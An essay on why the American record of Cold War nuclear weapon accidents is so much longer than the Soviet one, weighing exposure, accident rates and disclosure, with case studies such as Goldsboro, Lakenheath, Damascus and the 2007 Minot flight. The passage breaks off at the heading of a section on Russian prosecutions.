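# Comparing American and Soviet Nuclear Accident Records When the Archives Are Unequal

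## Two nuclear arsenals and the difference between a record and a rate

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and both had accidents with them. Bombs fell out of aircraft, missiles exploded in their silos and submarines sank with warheads aboard. Nobody has produced evidence that any of these accidents set off a nuclear explosion.

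The public knows far more about American nuclear accidents than Soviet ones. The American cases appear in official lists, released reports and several books, while the Soviet cases come mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. American weapons may have been more dangerous, or Americans may have disclosed more about their accidents. Two terms help separate these possibilities. The *accident record* is the set of accidents the public can know about. The *underlying rate* is how often accidents happened for a given amount of risky activity, whether or not anyone reported them. One country can have a longer record than another even if its underlying rate is lower.

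A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, arranged around the nuclear material to crush it and start a chain reaction. This works only if the explosive goes off at many points almost simultaneously, so a crash or fuel fire can detonate the explosive, kill people nearby and scatter plutonium or uranium without causing a nuclear explosion. Crews usually kept the nuclear material of some early American bombs in a separate capsule for safety, according to the Defense Department text reprinted with comments in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group.

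### The arsenals and who held the weapons

Disclosure is unequal even on how many weapons each country had. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, a figure the Pentagon released in 2010. Moscow has published no comparable series. Outside analysts put the Soviet peak at roughly 40,000 in the mid-1980s. In his working paper *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, gives the number only as "tens of thousands" and adds that thousands of them were on alert.

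Both countries put nuclear weapons on bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and both kept large numbers of shorter-range weapons, but in different proportions. The United States began with bombers and built a great many, including 2,060 B-47s by the Center for Defense Information's count. The B-47 could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so the Air Force rotated it through bases in England and North Africa. Until 1968 the Air Force also kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, a practice called airborne alert. By then the country had just over a thousand intercontinental missiles and 41 ballistic missile submarines.

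The Soviet Union had far fewer bombers able to reach North America and concentrated on missiles. Vladimir Verkhovtsev's *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Safety of Nuclear Weapons", 2011) dates Soviet parity in intercontinental missiles to the end of the 1960s and parity in warheads to the mid-1970s.

The United States made plutonium for its weapons at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, shaped it into weapon parts at Rocky Flats near Denver, and assembled warheads at Pantex in Texas. The main Soviet plutonium works were Mayak in the Urals and two sites in Siberia, all attached to closed cities that Soviet maps left out. A plant can have a lethal accident with no weapon nearby, so lists of weapon accidents mostly miss accidents at these plants.

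Physical custody of nuclear weapons affects both how accidents happen and who records them. In the United States, a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the nuclear parts at first, and the armed services took over during the 1950s. One accident could therefore leave records in several places, and when Defense and Energy Department researchers compiled the official accident list in the winter of 1980–81, they had to search the files of each military service and of the Commission's successor.

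Soviet custody was more concentrated. Podvig writes that for roughly the first decade, the weapons industry assembled and stored the weapons and would release them to the troops only when necessary. In 1958 a new military body, the 12th Main Directorate of the defense ministry, took over the job, which it still does. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, which the directorate's units would have brought out of storage when ordered. Two exceptions grew over time. From the late 1950s, ships' crews took custody of naval weapons once the weapons were aboard, and from the second half of the 1960s, missile crews took custody of armed missiles in silos.

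### What counts as an accident

The American military sorts nuclear mishaps by code words called flagwords. The Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), a manual for safety investigators, contains the current definitions.

| Flagword | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained event that could create a risk of war, such as the unauthorized launch of a nuclear-armed missile |
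| Broken Arrow | An event without that risk of war that involves an unauthorized launch or firing, a nuclear detonation, a non-nuclear explosion or fire in a weapon, plutonium or uranium contamination, a jettisoned weapon, or a real or perceived public hazard |
| Empty Quiver | A lost, stolen or seized weapon |
| Bent Spear | A lesser but significant event, such as damage that requires major rework, or a weapon that someone armed without authority |
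| Faded Giant | A release of radioactive material, or an exposure of people to radiation, above set doses |
| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency below the accident and incident categories, such as minor damage during loading |

In 2007 a U.S. Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, an incident classified as a Bent Spear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows*. Public records exist even for the lowest category, Dull Sword. The Black Vault, a website that collects released government files, has a page titled *Dull Sword Incidents* that offers 101 pages of material on the F-16 fighter alone.

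The accident categories are not fixed. The Navy's 1978 definitions, which the Center for Defense Information also prints, classed a lost or stolen weapon as a Broken Arrow. It is now classed as an Empty Quiver, although jettisoning a weapon is still a Broken Arrow. Officials have also reclassified individual cases. In January 1966, a nuclear warhead came off a Terrier missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce*, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Defense Department included the event in its 1968 list, but the researchers of 1980–81 removed it and classed it as a significant incident.

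The categories also don't rank events by how close they came to a nuclear explosion, as the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of American weapon accidents, complained to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*). A bomb dropped into the sea with no nuclear core inside is a Broken Arrow, but he said a lightning strike on an armed Jupiter missile would not be, even though it would be more likely to end in a full-scale detonation. The 2024 manual partly supports him, since it lists lightning damage under Dull Sword unless the damage is severe enough for a higher category.

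The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), an older American circular that was classified and written for commanders, draws the line between "accidents" and "incidents" in yet another place. Its Accident 1 involves an inert training bomb with no nuclear material. As a crew lowered the bomb from an aircraft, the arming wires pulled out and the firing sequence ran through to the detonators. The case taught a useful lesson about live bombs, but it would make no sense to count it alongside a bomber crash.

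No equivalent Soviet or Russian classification of weapon accidents appears to be public. Russian-language searches for one lead to scales and rules for civil nuclear plants. The 12th Main Directorate may well have its own scheme, but outsiders cannot look up how the Soviet military classified an event, so they use American terms or none. For example, the Atomic Archive website's case list, *Broken Arrows*, includes the 1961 reactor failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 among American bomb accidents. The American Navy's rules classed a submarine reactor accident as a Faded Giant, and the official American list excludes Faded Giants, so a tally based on such a page counts different kinds of accidents for the two countries.

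### From accidents to a public list

Suppose the definitional trouble is out of the way and both countries count the same kind of event. The length of each public list then depends on three quantities:

**known accidents = exposure × underlying rate × disclosure probability**

*Exposure* is the amount of risky activity, measured in armed flights, submarine patrols, weapon movements or another suitable unit. Exposure times the underlying accident rate gives the expected number of accidents. *Disclosure probability* is the chance that an accident that happened is now in the public record. Multiplying the expected number of accidents by this probability gives the expected number in the public record. When counts are small, the actual number will be somewhat higher or lower by chance.

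Disclosure has stages, and an accident can drop out at each of them.

An accident enters the record only if someone writes it down. Schlosser told Drollette that routine mistakes with bombs at NATO bases were "rarely jotted down and recorded". The Defense Department concedes that reporting rules differed between the services in the early years, and it considers it possible but unlikely that its list omits an early accident.

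Documents also have to survive. The Black Vault's *Broken Arrow Incidents* describes a 2009 request for one document. In March 2015, the requester learned that the government had shredded it. This is one requester's account of one file, but it comes from the United States, the country with the better archive.

Finally, someone has to release the document, or someone who knows about the accident has to talk. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request American federal records, but agencies can withhold classified material. Schlosser obtained the 1967 circular this way, with parts redacted. One entry describes a bomb that accidentally fell from an aircraft, exploded and injured civilians, but the censor blacked out the type of bomb. Releases can lengthen a record long after the events. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace the official American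 list from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. Some of the additions were new accidents, including a missile explosion in Arkansas in September 1980, but most had happened years before they were added.

On the paper route the chances multiply. If the chance of a written report is 0.8, the chance that the report survives is 0.7 and the chance of release is 0.5, the accident reaches the public with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. A witness can skip the first two stages, though, because people remember things that nobody filed. Give a witness an independent 0.1 chance of speaking up, and the accident stays hidden only if both routes fail: 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648. The disclosure probability rises to about 0.35. (These are made-up figures. In practice the routes are probably not independent, since a dramatic accident tends to produce both more paper and more witnesses.)

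Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent". Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because nobody wrote reports, because somebody destroyed them, or because they remain intact in a Moscow archive.

### An example with invented numbers

Northland and Southland are two imaginary countries. Northland's public list has 30 accidents and Southland's has 9. The table gives one history for Northland and three different histories for Southland, each producing the same list of 9. All the numbers are invented.

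| | Weapon movements | Accidents per 1,000 movements | Accidents that happened | Disclosure probability | Accidents on the public list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 20,000 | 2 | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Southland, if secretive | 10,000 | 9 | 90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Southland, if less active | 6,000 | 2 | 12 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Southland, if more careful | 20,000 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.75 | 9 |

If Southland is secretive, it had more than twice as many accidents as Northland, yet its list is less than a third as long. This is *reporting bias*, a false difference between two records caused by unequal probabilities of disclosure. If Southland is less active or more careful, there is no reporting bias, and its shorter list reflects a real difference in the number of accidents. A reader who has only the two lists cannot tell which history is true.

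Outside information on any one factor narrows the possibilities. The ratio of the lists, 30 to 9, is about 3.3. Suppose an archivist could show that a Northland accident was 7.5 times as likely to become public as a Southland accident. Dividing 3.3 by 7.5 gives about 0.44, so Northland would have had fewer than half as many accidents as Southland. Judging which country handled its weapons better would also require good figures for exposure, so that the underlying rates could be compared.

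The formula simplifies by giving each country a single disclosure probability. The probability varies with the accident, since a sunken submarine is much harder to hide than a bomb that rolled off a trailer inside a guarded depot. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, though he allows that some incidents in transport may have gone unreported. His judgment is informed by decades with the sources, but no outsider has a full list to check it against.

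### Three explanations

Each factor in the formula could explain why the American record is longer. The United States may have had more accidents for the same amount of weapons handling. It may have disclosed a larger share of its accidents. Or it may have carried out more risky operations, which would have led to more accidents even if its crews were as careful as Soviet crews.

Verkhovtsev, who headed the 12th Main Directorate in the late 2000s, claims that there has never been an accident with a Soviet or Russian nuclear warhead. He credits strict staff selection, teams of at least three people for every operation, and personal responsibility at each step. If he is right, the underlying accident rate is zero. That is hard to reconcile with the armed missiles that Podvig describes exploding in Soviet silos in 1967, unless Verkhovtsev is using "accident" in some narrow sense that he doesn't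 specify.

Schlosser told Drollette that there must have been a number of Soviet Broken Arrows, and he pointed to the country's high rate of industrial accidents as a proxy. On that view, the Soviet record is short mainly because of secrecy. The proxy is a reasonable starting guess, but it is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because Soviet leaders could have taken far more care with warheads than with factories. Podvig instead emphasizes exposure. He writes that, by all indications, Soviet bombers took off with nuclear weapons only for nuclear tests, so there was almost no opportunity for the kind of crash that fills the American list.

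The three explanations can all be true at once, and the share of the gap that each one accounts for can vary with the type of activity. For bombers, exposure might explain nearly all of it. At sea, both countries ran continuous patrols, and the Soviet record is not short. Podvig counts three nuclear-armed submarines lost with 25 weapons aboard, along with numerous fires and other accidents in port. Both countries' factories processed plutonium and enriched uranium on an industrial scale for decades. With heavy exposure on both sides, a large gap between the two factory records would have to come mostly from the underlying rate or from disclosure.

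## American accident lists and the documents released behind them

The official list of 32 accidents, which people usually quote, is a small part of the American accident record. The record also includes a formerly secret military list with about a thousand entries, a laboratory study that counted the weapons involved, and a growing number of investigation reports on single accidents, some released sixty years after the event. Most of this became public because someone asked for a particular document.

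### The official list of 32

The Arkansas missile explosion of September 1980 prompted the Defense Department to prepare the list, according to Unredacted (2013), the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group. The explosion had thrown a Titan II missile's warhead into a ditch. The Air Force had already released 26 of the list's 32 summaries in 1977, and one of the remaining six covered the Arkansas accident.

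The researchers who compiled the list applied 1980 definitions to events as far back as 1950. Sometimes this made the record more accurate. In 1968 the Defense Department had announced that a Titan I missile burned in its silo near Moses Lake, Washington, in 1963. The researchers found that only a small retrorocket had fired and that neither the missile nor the warhead was damaged, so they dropped the case from the list.

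The short summaries leave out a good deal. For diplomatic reasons, the department withheld the location of every overseas accident except two bomber crashes that spread nuclear material widely, at Palomares in Spain (1966) and near Thule in Greenland (1968). The summary of Accident No. 7, from July 1956, therefore gives the location only as "Overseas Base". The Center for Defense Information identified it as Lakenheath, an airfield in eastern England, where a B-47 slid off the runway into a storage bunker containing three Mark 6 bombs. The summaries can also understate damage. In March 1958, a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, and its high explosive went off in a family's garden. The official summary mentions property damage. Unredacted adds that the explosion destroyed the family's house and damaged five other homes and a church.

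The choice of accidents is also odd. Schlosser told Drollette that 16 of the 32 could not have led to a nuclear detonation. In one of these, at Medina, Texas, in 1963, a bunker full of explosive spheres from dismantled bombs blew up after workers had removed the nuclear cores and stored them elsewhere.

At least one event that seems to fit the list's definition is missing from it. The definition covers the burning of a nuclear weapon, and the circular that the Defense Atomic Support Agency issued to commanders in 1967 describes a storage building fire in which the explosives of a T-4 nuclear demolition charge burned. The charge was a live stockpile weapon. The Defense Department wrote that the Army had never had an event serious enough for the list, but demolition charges were mainly Army weapons, although the entry doesn't name the service that held this one. The charge may have had no nuclear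 material in it at the time, but the list includes Medina, where the cores were missing.

### The secret list of 1957–1967

The 1967 circular is 225 pages long. According to Schlosser, it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents reported between July 1957 and March 1967.

Many entries concern loading and transport. Live bombs fell off hoists, aircraft elevators and trailers. During unloading, a crewman who had been on a 22-hour mission reached for the bomb bay door lever, hit the bomb release instead, and dropped a hydrogen bomb out of the aircraft. Sailors passing a Mark 12 bomb between two ships in rough water lost it when the cable went slack. It floated until someone recovered it, with about a pint of water inside. Nextgov's *Q&A*, an interview with Schlosser, quotes some worse accidents from his book, including one in which a warhead came off a Jupiter missile when corrosion set off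 its explosive bolts.

The thousand entries don't correspond one-to-one with accidents involving nuclear weapons. Some involve inert training bombs, and one involves only a box of detonators that something had apparently fallen on. But a single entry can also cover several events. Accident 7 covers three crashes, in each of which an aircraft burned with live weapons aboard. The first entry under "incidents", about a bomb trolley that broke away from its truck, mentions five similar cases.

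The circular is most useful where it describes an accident that is also on the public list. On January 31, 1958, a B-47 burned for seven hours on the runway of an unnamed overseas base. The public summary reports some contamination near the wreck, none after the cleanup, and slight traces on one fire truck and one fireman's clothing. Accident 24 in the secret list is almost certainly the same fire. According to that entry, the nuclear capsule, or core, apparently melted into the debris, which was heavily contaminated. Bomb disposal men from another base picked up radioactive dust on their shoes and clothes and carried it to their car and back to their own base. The agency considered their exposure well below the health limits of the day. The entry does not show the public summary to be outright false, but the summary does not mention that the core apparently melted or that contamination left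 the base.

### What the large numbers count

When Schlosser's book *Command and Control* appeared in September 2013, news reports gave several different totals for American accidents. Nextgov cited a 1970 report that counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in "significant" mishaps from 1950 to March 1968. Sandia National Laboratories, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had ordered the report. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* gave at least 700 accidents and incidents involving 1,250 weapons over almost the same period.

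These figures are compatible: 700 is the number of events, while 1,250 is the number of weapons involved and 1,200 is a rounded minimum for that same number. A single crash or fire can involve several weapons, and the average is just under two per event.

| Count | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official list | 1950–1980 | Accidents that met the Defense Department's definition | 32 |
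| Defense Atomic Support Agency circular | July 1957–March 1967 | Accidents and incidents of all sizes, some with training weapons | About 1,000 |
| Los Angeles Times, from Schlosser | 1950–1968 | "Significant" accidents and incidents | At least 700 |
| Nextgov, from the Sandia study | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons involved in "significant" accidents and incidents | At least 1,200 |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The larger totals also can't be fairly compared with what is known about Soviet accidents, because they include incidents such as dropped bombs and broken trolleys, and no outsider has a Soviet list of those. The Soviet cases that Podvig describes are sunken submarines and missiles that blew up in their silos, the kind of events that would qualify for the list of 32.

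Even within the American files, more entries can simply mean better reporting. In *Command and Control*, Schlosser writes that the armed services reported weapon accidents poorly until 1959 and then reported about 130 a year. A graph of those reports would jump at the end of the 1950s even if accidents had not become more frequent.

### How a document gets released

A FOIA request has to describe a record well enough for officials to find it. In July 2015 John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, requested three Sandia summaries of nuclear accidents, dated 1966, 1968 and 1971, identifying them by title, date and control number. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2015), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, sent its final response eight weeks later, after its lawyers in Albuquerque had passed the request to the federal field office that oversees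 Sandia. The procedure works well for people who already know which documents exist, but others cannot supply details such as a control number.

Once officials find a record, reviewers black out whatever an exemption covers. Most cuts to nuclear weapons records rely on two of the law's nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers information classified under a presidential order, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Many of the cuts in the 1967 circular carry the label "(b)(3): 42 USC 2162(a)", which refers to Exemption 3 and a section of that Act.

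The Act protects two kinds of information. Restricted Data mostly covers how to design and make nuclear weapons. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, covers their military use, including where they were stationed. Under these rules, the government withholds even the names of most countries that hosted American weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013).

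A location can remain officially classified after documents naming it are public. A State Department memorandum from the day of the 1958 runway fire names the base as Sidi Slimane in Morocco. Researchers found the memorandum in open files at the National Archives, and the National Security Archive has published it. In 2013 the National Security Archive's William Burr reported that the Atomic Energy Act still prevented the official declassification of the site.

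Schlosser complained to Nextgov that officials often classify information to spare bureaucracies embarrassment, even when the weapons no longer exist. Cases like Sidi Slimane suggest he is partly right. But some of the redacted text is presumably weapon design information, and a reader can't tell which redactions protect designs and which only prevent embarrassment.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. Anyone can also ask an agency to re-examine a particular classified document through a separate procedure called mandatory declassification review.

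### What the National Security Archive obtained

The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group despite its name, has used all of these routes since the 1980s. Its *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes two Sandia safety studies that the Archive obtained through declassification review. One, from 1987, describes how Sandia experts in the mid-1970s identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention because they might detonate in an accident.

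The same collection includes a State Department history of the Palomares and Thule accidents. The department first released it with large cuts. After an appeal, a review panel restored the text except for two deletions, both about Thule. Some appendices were missing, apparently because the department could not find them.

The Archive also obtained a history by William Stevens, a retired Sandia safety engineer. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) set out to explain in unclassified form how the laboratory's work on weapon safety, security and control (S2C) had developed. Sandia decided that the full text was too detailed for the low classification he had intended, so he wrote a shorter version, which the Energy Department then classified as secret. The Archive requested the document in March 2014 and posted a redacted copy in November 2022 (National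 Security Archive, 2022). At the time, it was still appealing the deletions, which cover much of the section on the Goldsboro accident.

The remaining text includes hazards that no accident list would contain. For example, a safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause a missile to fire by tampering with the shielding on the launch circuits. The Navy had to modify equipment and procedures across the fleet. Stevens also lists more than 200 reports as references. Many are still classified, but other researchers can at least use the list to request them by title.

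Twenty years before Schlosser, the political scientist Scott Sagan used military histories and other declassified records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to reconstruct how the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, operated day to day. The official summary of the Thule accident doesn't explain what the bomber was doing there. According to the National Security Archive, which refers readers to Sagan for the background, the command kept a B-52 over the early-warning radar at Thule at all hours so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. Sagan saw a danger in this backup, because if a bomber had crashed near the radar and one of its bombs had detonated, the accident would have looked like an attack on the radar.

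### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. The accident was never a secret. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* quotes the banner headline in the *Greensboro Record*, "Jet Carrying A-Weapons Crashes". The Air Force announced there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

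Popular writers told a more frightening story, in which the bombs were 24 megatons each and five of the six safety devices on one of them had failed. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, wrote a two-page critique of one popular account. He found mistakes in it, including an exaggerated yield, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *The final switch* (2013), but he agreed with its main point. By his count the bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more, which left only a low-voltage switch. Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role in the B-52".

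Schlosser got the memo through FOIA and gave it to the *Guardian*, which published it in September 2013, 44 years after it was written. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reported the news the same day.

The 1987 Sandia review, which Wellerstein quotes, describes what happened to the first bomb. Each bomb had a pin that kept its internal generator from starting, which the crew could pull from the cockpit with a lanyard. As the aircraft broke apart, its twisting pulled the pin from the first bomb, as a crewman would have done in a real attack. When the bomb fell clear, a cable pulled out and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches operated on the way down, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate because nobody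 had sent the 28-volt signal from the cockpit needed to move its ready/safe switch from "safe".

The second bomb fell without a parachute. A Sandia report written within weeks of the crash, which the National Security Archive published with cuts in 2014, shows that this bomb's timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts that a detonation would have required. The Archive at first concluded from this that the second bomb had come closest to exploding. It corrected this two days later, after hearing from Schlosser. In 2021 the website Government Attic obtained a much fuller copy of the report, together with a second Sandia report on the crash.

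People can still disagree about how close Goldsboro came to a nuclear explosion. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, one engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed and others could say every switch but one had operated. The film also mentions some thirty other incidents in which a ready/safe switch moved when it shouldn't have. Nobody can calculate a probability of failure from that number without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. But one of the two switches at Goldsboro ended up on "armed", which makes the Air Force's statement that there was no danger very hard to defend. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, evidently did not believe it. He told a government meeting in January 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance".

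The Goldsboro accident was in the public record from the first day, so it could be counted, but it took half a century to document how serious it was. It could take as long to document the seriousness of a Soviet accident known only from a sentence in somebody's memoirs.

In a less famous accident in December 1964, a crew checking the security electronics of a Minuteman missile in a South Dakota silo repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which set off a small rocket. The warhead fell about 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. The official list includes the accident, but a Sandia report that Government Attic obtained in 2021 shows that the experts were also worried about the recovery. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force had been ready to lift the warhead out without outside advice, and rocket engineers feared that static electricity from the hoist could cause a detonation.

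### The Lakenheath fire, 1961

A second accident happened at Lakenheath about a week before Goldsboro. An American F-100D fighter was on alert there with a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under it. When the pilot started the engine, the plane's underwing fuel tanks accidentally fell, ruptured on the runway and caught fire. Flames engulfed the bomb, but firefighters put them out before its high explosive could detonate.

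This accident is not on the list of 32. Schlosser learned of it from a document released under FOIA, and he told Drollette that the American and British governments had both denied it ever happened. He thinks it was left off because it happened abroad, where accidents are "easier to sweep under the rug".

Location alone cannot explain why the Defense Department left out the 1961 fire at Lakenheath. The official list includes the 1956 crash there, with the name of the base removed. It also includes a very similar fire from January 1959, when an F-100 on alert at an unnamed Pacific base dropped its fuel tanks while starting up and the fuel caught fire around its bomb. An entry in the Defense Atomic Support Agency circular that seems to describe the 1959 fire records that part of the bomb's case melted and fell off. The omitted fire was the more dangerous of the two because the Mark 28 at Lakenheath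 had its nuclear material sealed inside, while the nuclear capsule in the 1959 case was stored away from the aircraft.

The compilers may have omitted the accident because the two governments had already denied it, or because the report never reached the files they searched. The documents released so far don't show the reason. Either way, a reader of the official list would have no reason to suspect that the accident had happened.

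### What Sandia's own engineers had not seen

Schlosser showed the 1967 circular to Stevens and to Bob Peurifoy, another leading safety engineer at Sandia during the Cold War. Neither had seen it before, and many of the events in it were new to them. Schlosser told Drollette that reading it greatly upset them.

They did have some accident records. Schlosser's book describes Stevens going through the Defense Atomic Support Agency's accident reports in 1968, and Sandia had its own accident summaries, which Greenewald later requested. But Nextgov reports that the Pentagon considered hundreds of incidents too minor to pass on to Sandia's safety officials. A designer of safety devices would have wanted to know about many of them. The first five entries in the circular all concern firing systems that went off by mistake in training or test weapons.

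Carl Carlson, the physicist who apparently drafted Sandia's 1959 safety study, had trouble getting accident data from the armed services. He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2014 the National Security Archive still did not know whether the department had done so. The laboratories did not reliably receive information about operations either. Schlosser told Nextgov that weapon designers in the 1950s did not know crews were taking bombs out of bunkers and loading them onto aircraft for ground alert.

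This affects how much weight to give an official's assurance that there were no accidents. Peurifoy and Stevens had security clearances, decades of experience and a professional need to know, but they missed a large part of their own country's record. Verkhovtsev, who denies that any Soviet or Russian warhead ever had an accident, was better placed to know because his directorate handled the weapons. But he took charge of it only in the mid-2000s, long after most of the events in question, so he too depended on what earlier officers chose to record.

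## Insiders who disclosed accidents in the United States and Russia

Peurifoy and Stevens had never heard of many of the accidents in their own country's files. Even so, they and some American airmen and Russian naval officers told outsiders much that was not in any public document at the time. Witnesses can explain what an official summary left out, but they can also misremember or may never have known the important part, so their testimony needs to be weighed separately from documents.

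### Two engineers at Sandia

Peurifoy mainly disclosed a hazard rather than an accident. As head of weapon development at Sandia in the 1970s, he concluded that several older weapons might behave unpredictably in a fire or a crash. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter to Washington asking the government to retire or modify seven weapons carried by aircraft. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Sandia staff then showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, which some took as an attack on their management.

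Fourteen years later one of these weapons, the W69 warhead on the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM-A), was still on bombers standing alert. According to Stevens, Peurifoy tried to warn the council that oversaw nuclear weapons in February 1988 by asking an Energy Department official to arrange a briefing, but he got no reply. Sandia's president signed a letter of concern the next year, but to protect the laboratory's relationships he softened the wording and sent it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had proposed. He got no reply either.

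In April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and attended a briefing by Peurifoy. Glenn asked whether the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, had heard any of this, and offered to raise it with him. The consultant who was to brief Watkins insisted that Peurifoy attend, but even then Peurifoy's superiors at first wanted him at a staff meeting instead.

The public found out in May 1990, when the *Washington Post* reported the problem. Stevens credits "a leak to the media" but doesn't name the source. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) describes a Senate hearing that soon confirmed the report, at which the directors of all three weapons laboratories said the missile should come off alert bombers. They feared that a fire would break the warhead open and scatter radioactive material, though they thought a nuclear detonation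 much less likely. Their testimony seemed to surprise the Defense and Energy Departments, according to a *Post* story reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1990). In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers, and in December he made the order permanent. By then a joint study by the two departments had also found the missile's safety inadequate.

After retiring in 1991, Peurifoy spoke at length to Schlosser, and he and Stevens both appear in the film of Schlosser's book. *The Accident Report*, a clip on the PBS website, covers their shock at how vulnerable the weapons were. Stevens died in 2016, and his own history became public six years later.

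Neither man went to prison or lost his job over this, but dissent had consequences. Peurifoy reportedly received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn. Gordon Moe, the consultant who briefed Watkins, worked for a firm that depended on military contracts. Stevens writes that Moe's persistence annoyed the firm's customers and that Moe left the firm. Peurifoy used only official channels and kept the secrets he was supposed to keep. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy often told him he wished he had been braver.

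The two engineers added few new accidents to the American record. They mainly changed how people understood the accidents already in it, because they could explain which safety devices had worked and which might fail next time.

### The airmen at Damascus

The Air Force could hardly have hidden the explosion of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, after evacuating nearby residents. Airmen who were there have since supplied much of what the public knows about the hours before the explosion.

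On the evening of September 18, 1980, a 21-year-old repairman named David Powell dropped a wrench socket. It fell about 80 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. The crew left the site. Greg Devlin and Rex Hukle then broke through a locked steel door with a crowbar and hand tools, but could not open the blast doors behind it. David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy went in after them and measured fuel vapor at the top of the scale. The missile exploded at about 3 a.m. Livingston died that day, and the explosion and rescue injured 21 others.

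Devlin told his story on public radio, as did Ronald Gray, a quality-control chief whom the Air Force sent to investigate two days after the explosion, according to KCRW's *US Nuclear Weapons, Past and Future*. Powell and the colonel who commanded the missile wing appear in the film, according to the cast list published by WHRO, a Virginia public broadcaster.

The official findings agree with the airmen about the socket, the leak and the explosion, but not about who was responsible for switching on a fan. In *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, Sagan writes that Livingston switched on the fan and a spark from it ignited the vapor. The Air Force said nobody had ordered him to do so, which Kennedy strongly disputed. Without Kennedy, the only public version would have been the one that blamed Livingston, who had died.

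Kennedy received an official reprimand for his conduct at the site. In May 1981 the Air Force awarded him, Livingston and four others a medal for heroism. Forty years after the accident, Powell said he still replayed that night in his head every day, according to *AMC Heritage* (2020), an article in the Air Force safety magazine *The Mobility Forum*. None of the airmen seems to have been punished for talking publicly about the accident.

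### The Minot leak

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana. The aircraft sat on the ground at the two bases for more than 24 hours without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Sagan adds that in an emergency the pilots would not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons, because they didn't know they were carrying any.

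*Military Times* published the story six days after the flight. Its reporter, Michael Hoffman, cited three officers who asked not to be named because they were not authorized to discuss the incident. The Air Force then acknowledged a serious error with munitions. In October it published the results of an investigation, relieved several commanders and barred dozens of airmen from nuclear work. The following June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads, citing this flight and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan.

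The public still doesn't know who the three officers were, so outsiders can't tell whether they suffered for the leak. Congress or an inspector might have revealed the flight later without them. But the Air Force does not normally discuss where its nuclear weapons are, and a Bent Spear is too minor for the official list of accidents. The Minot flight reached the newspapers in less than a week, whereas the Jones memo on Goldsboro took 44 years.

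### Two Russian prosecutions

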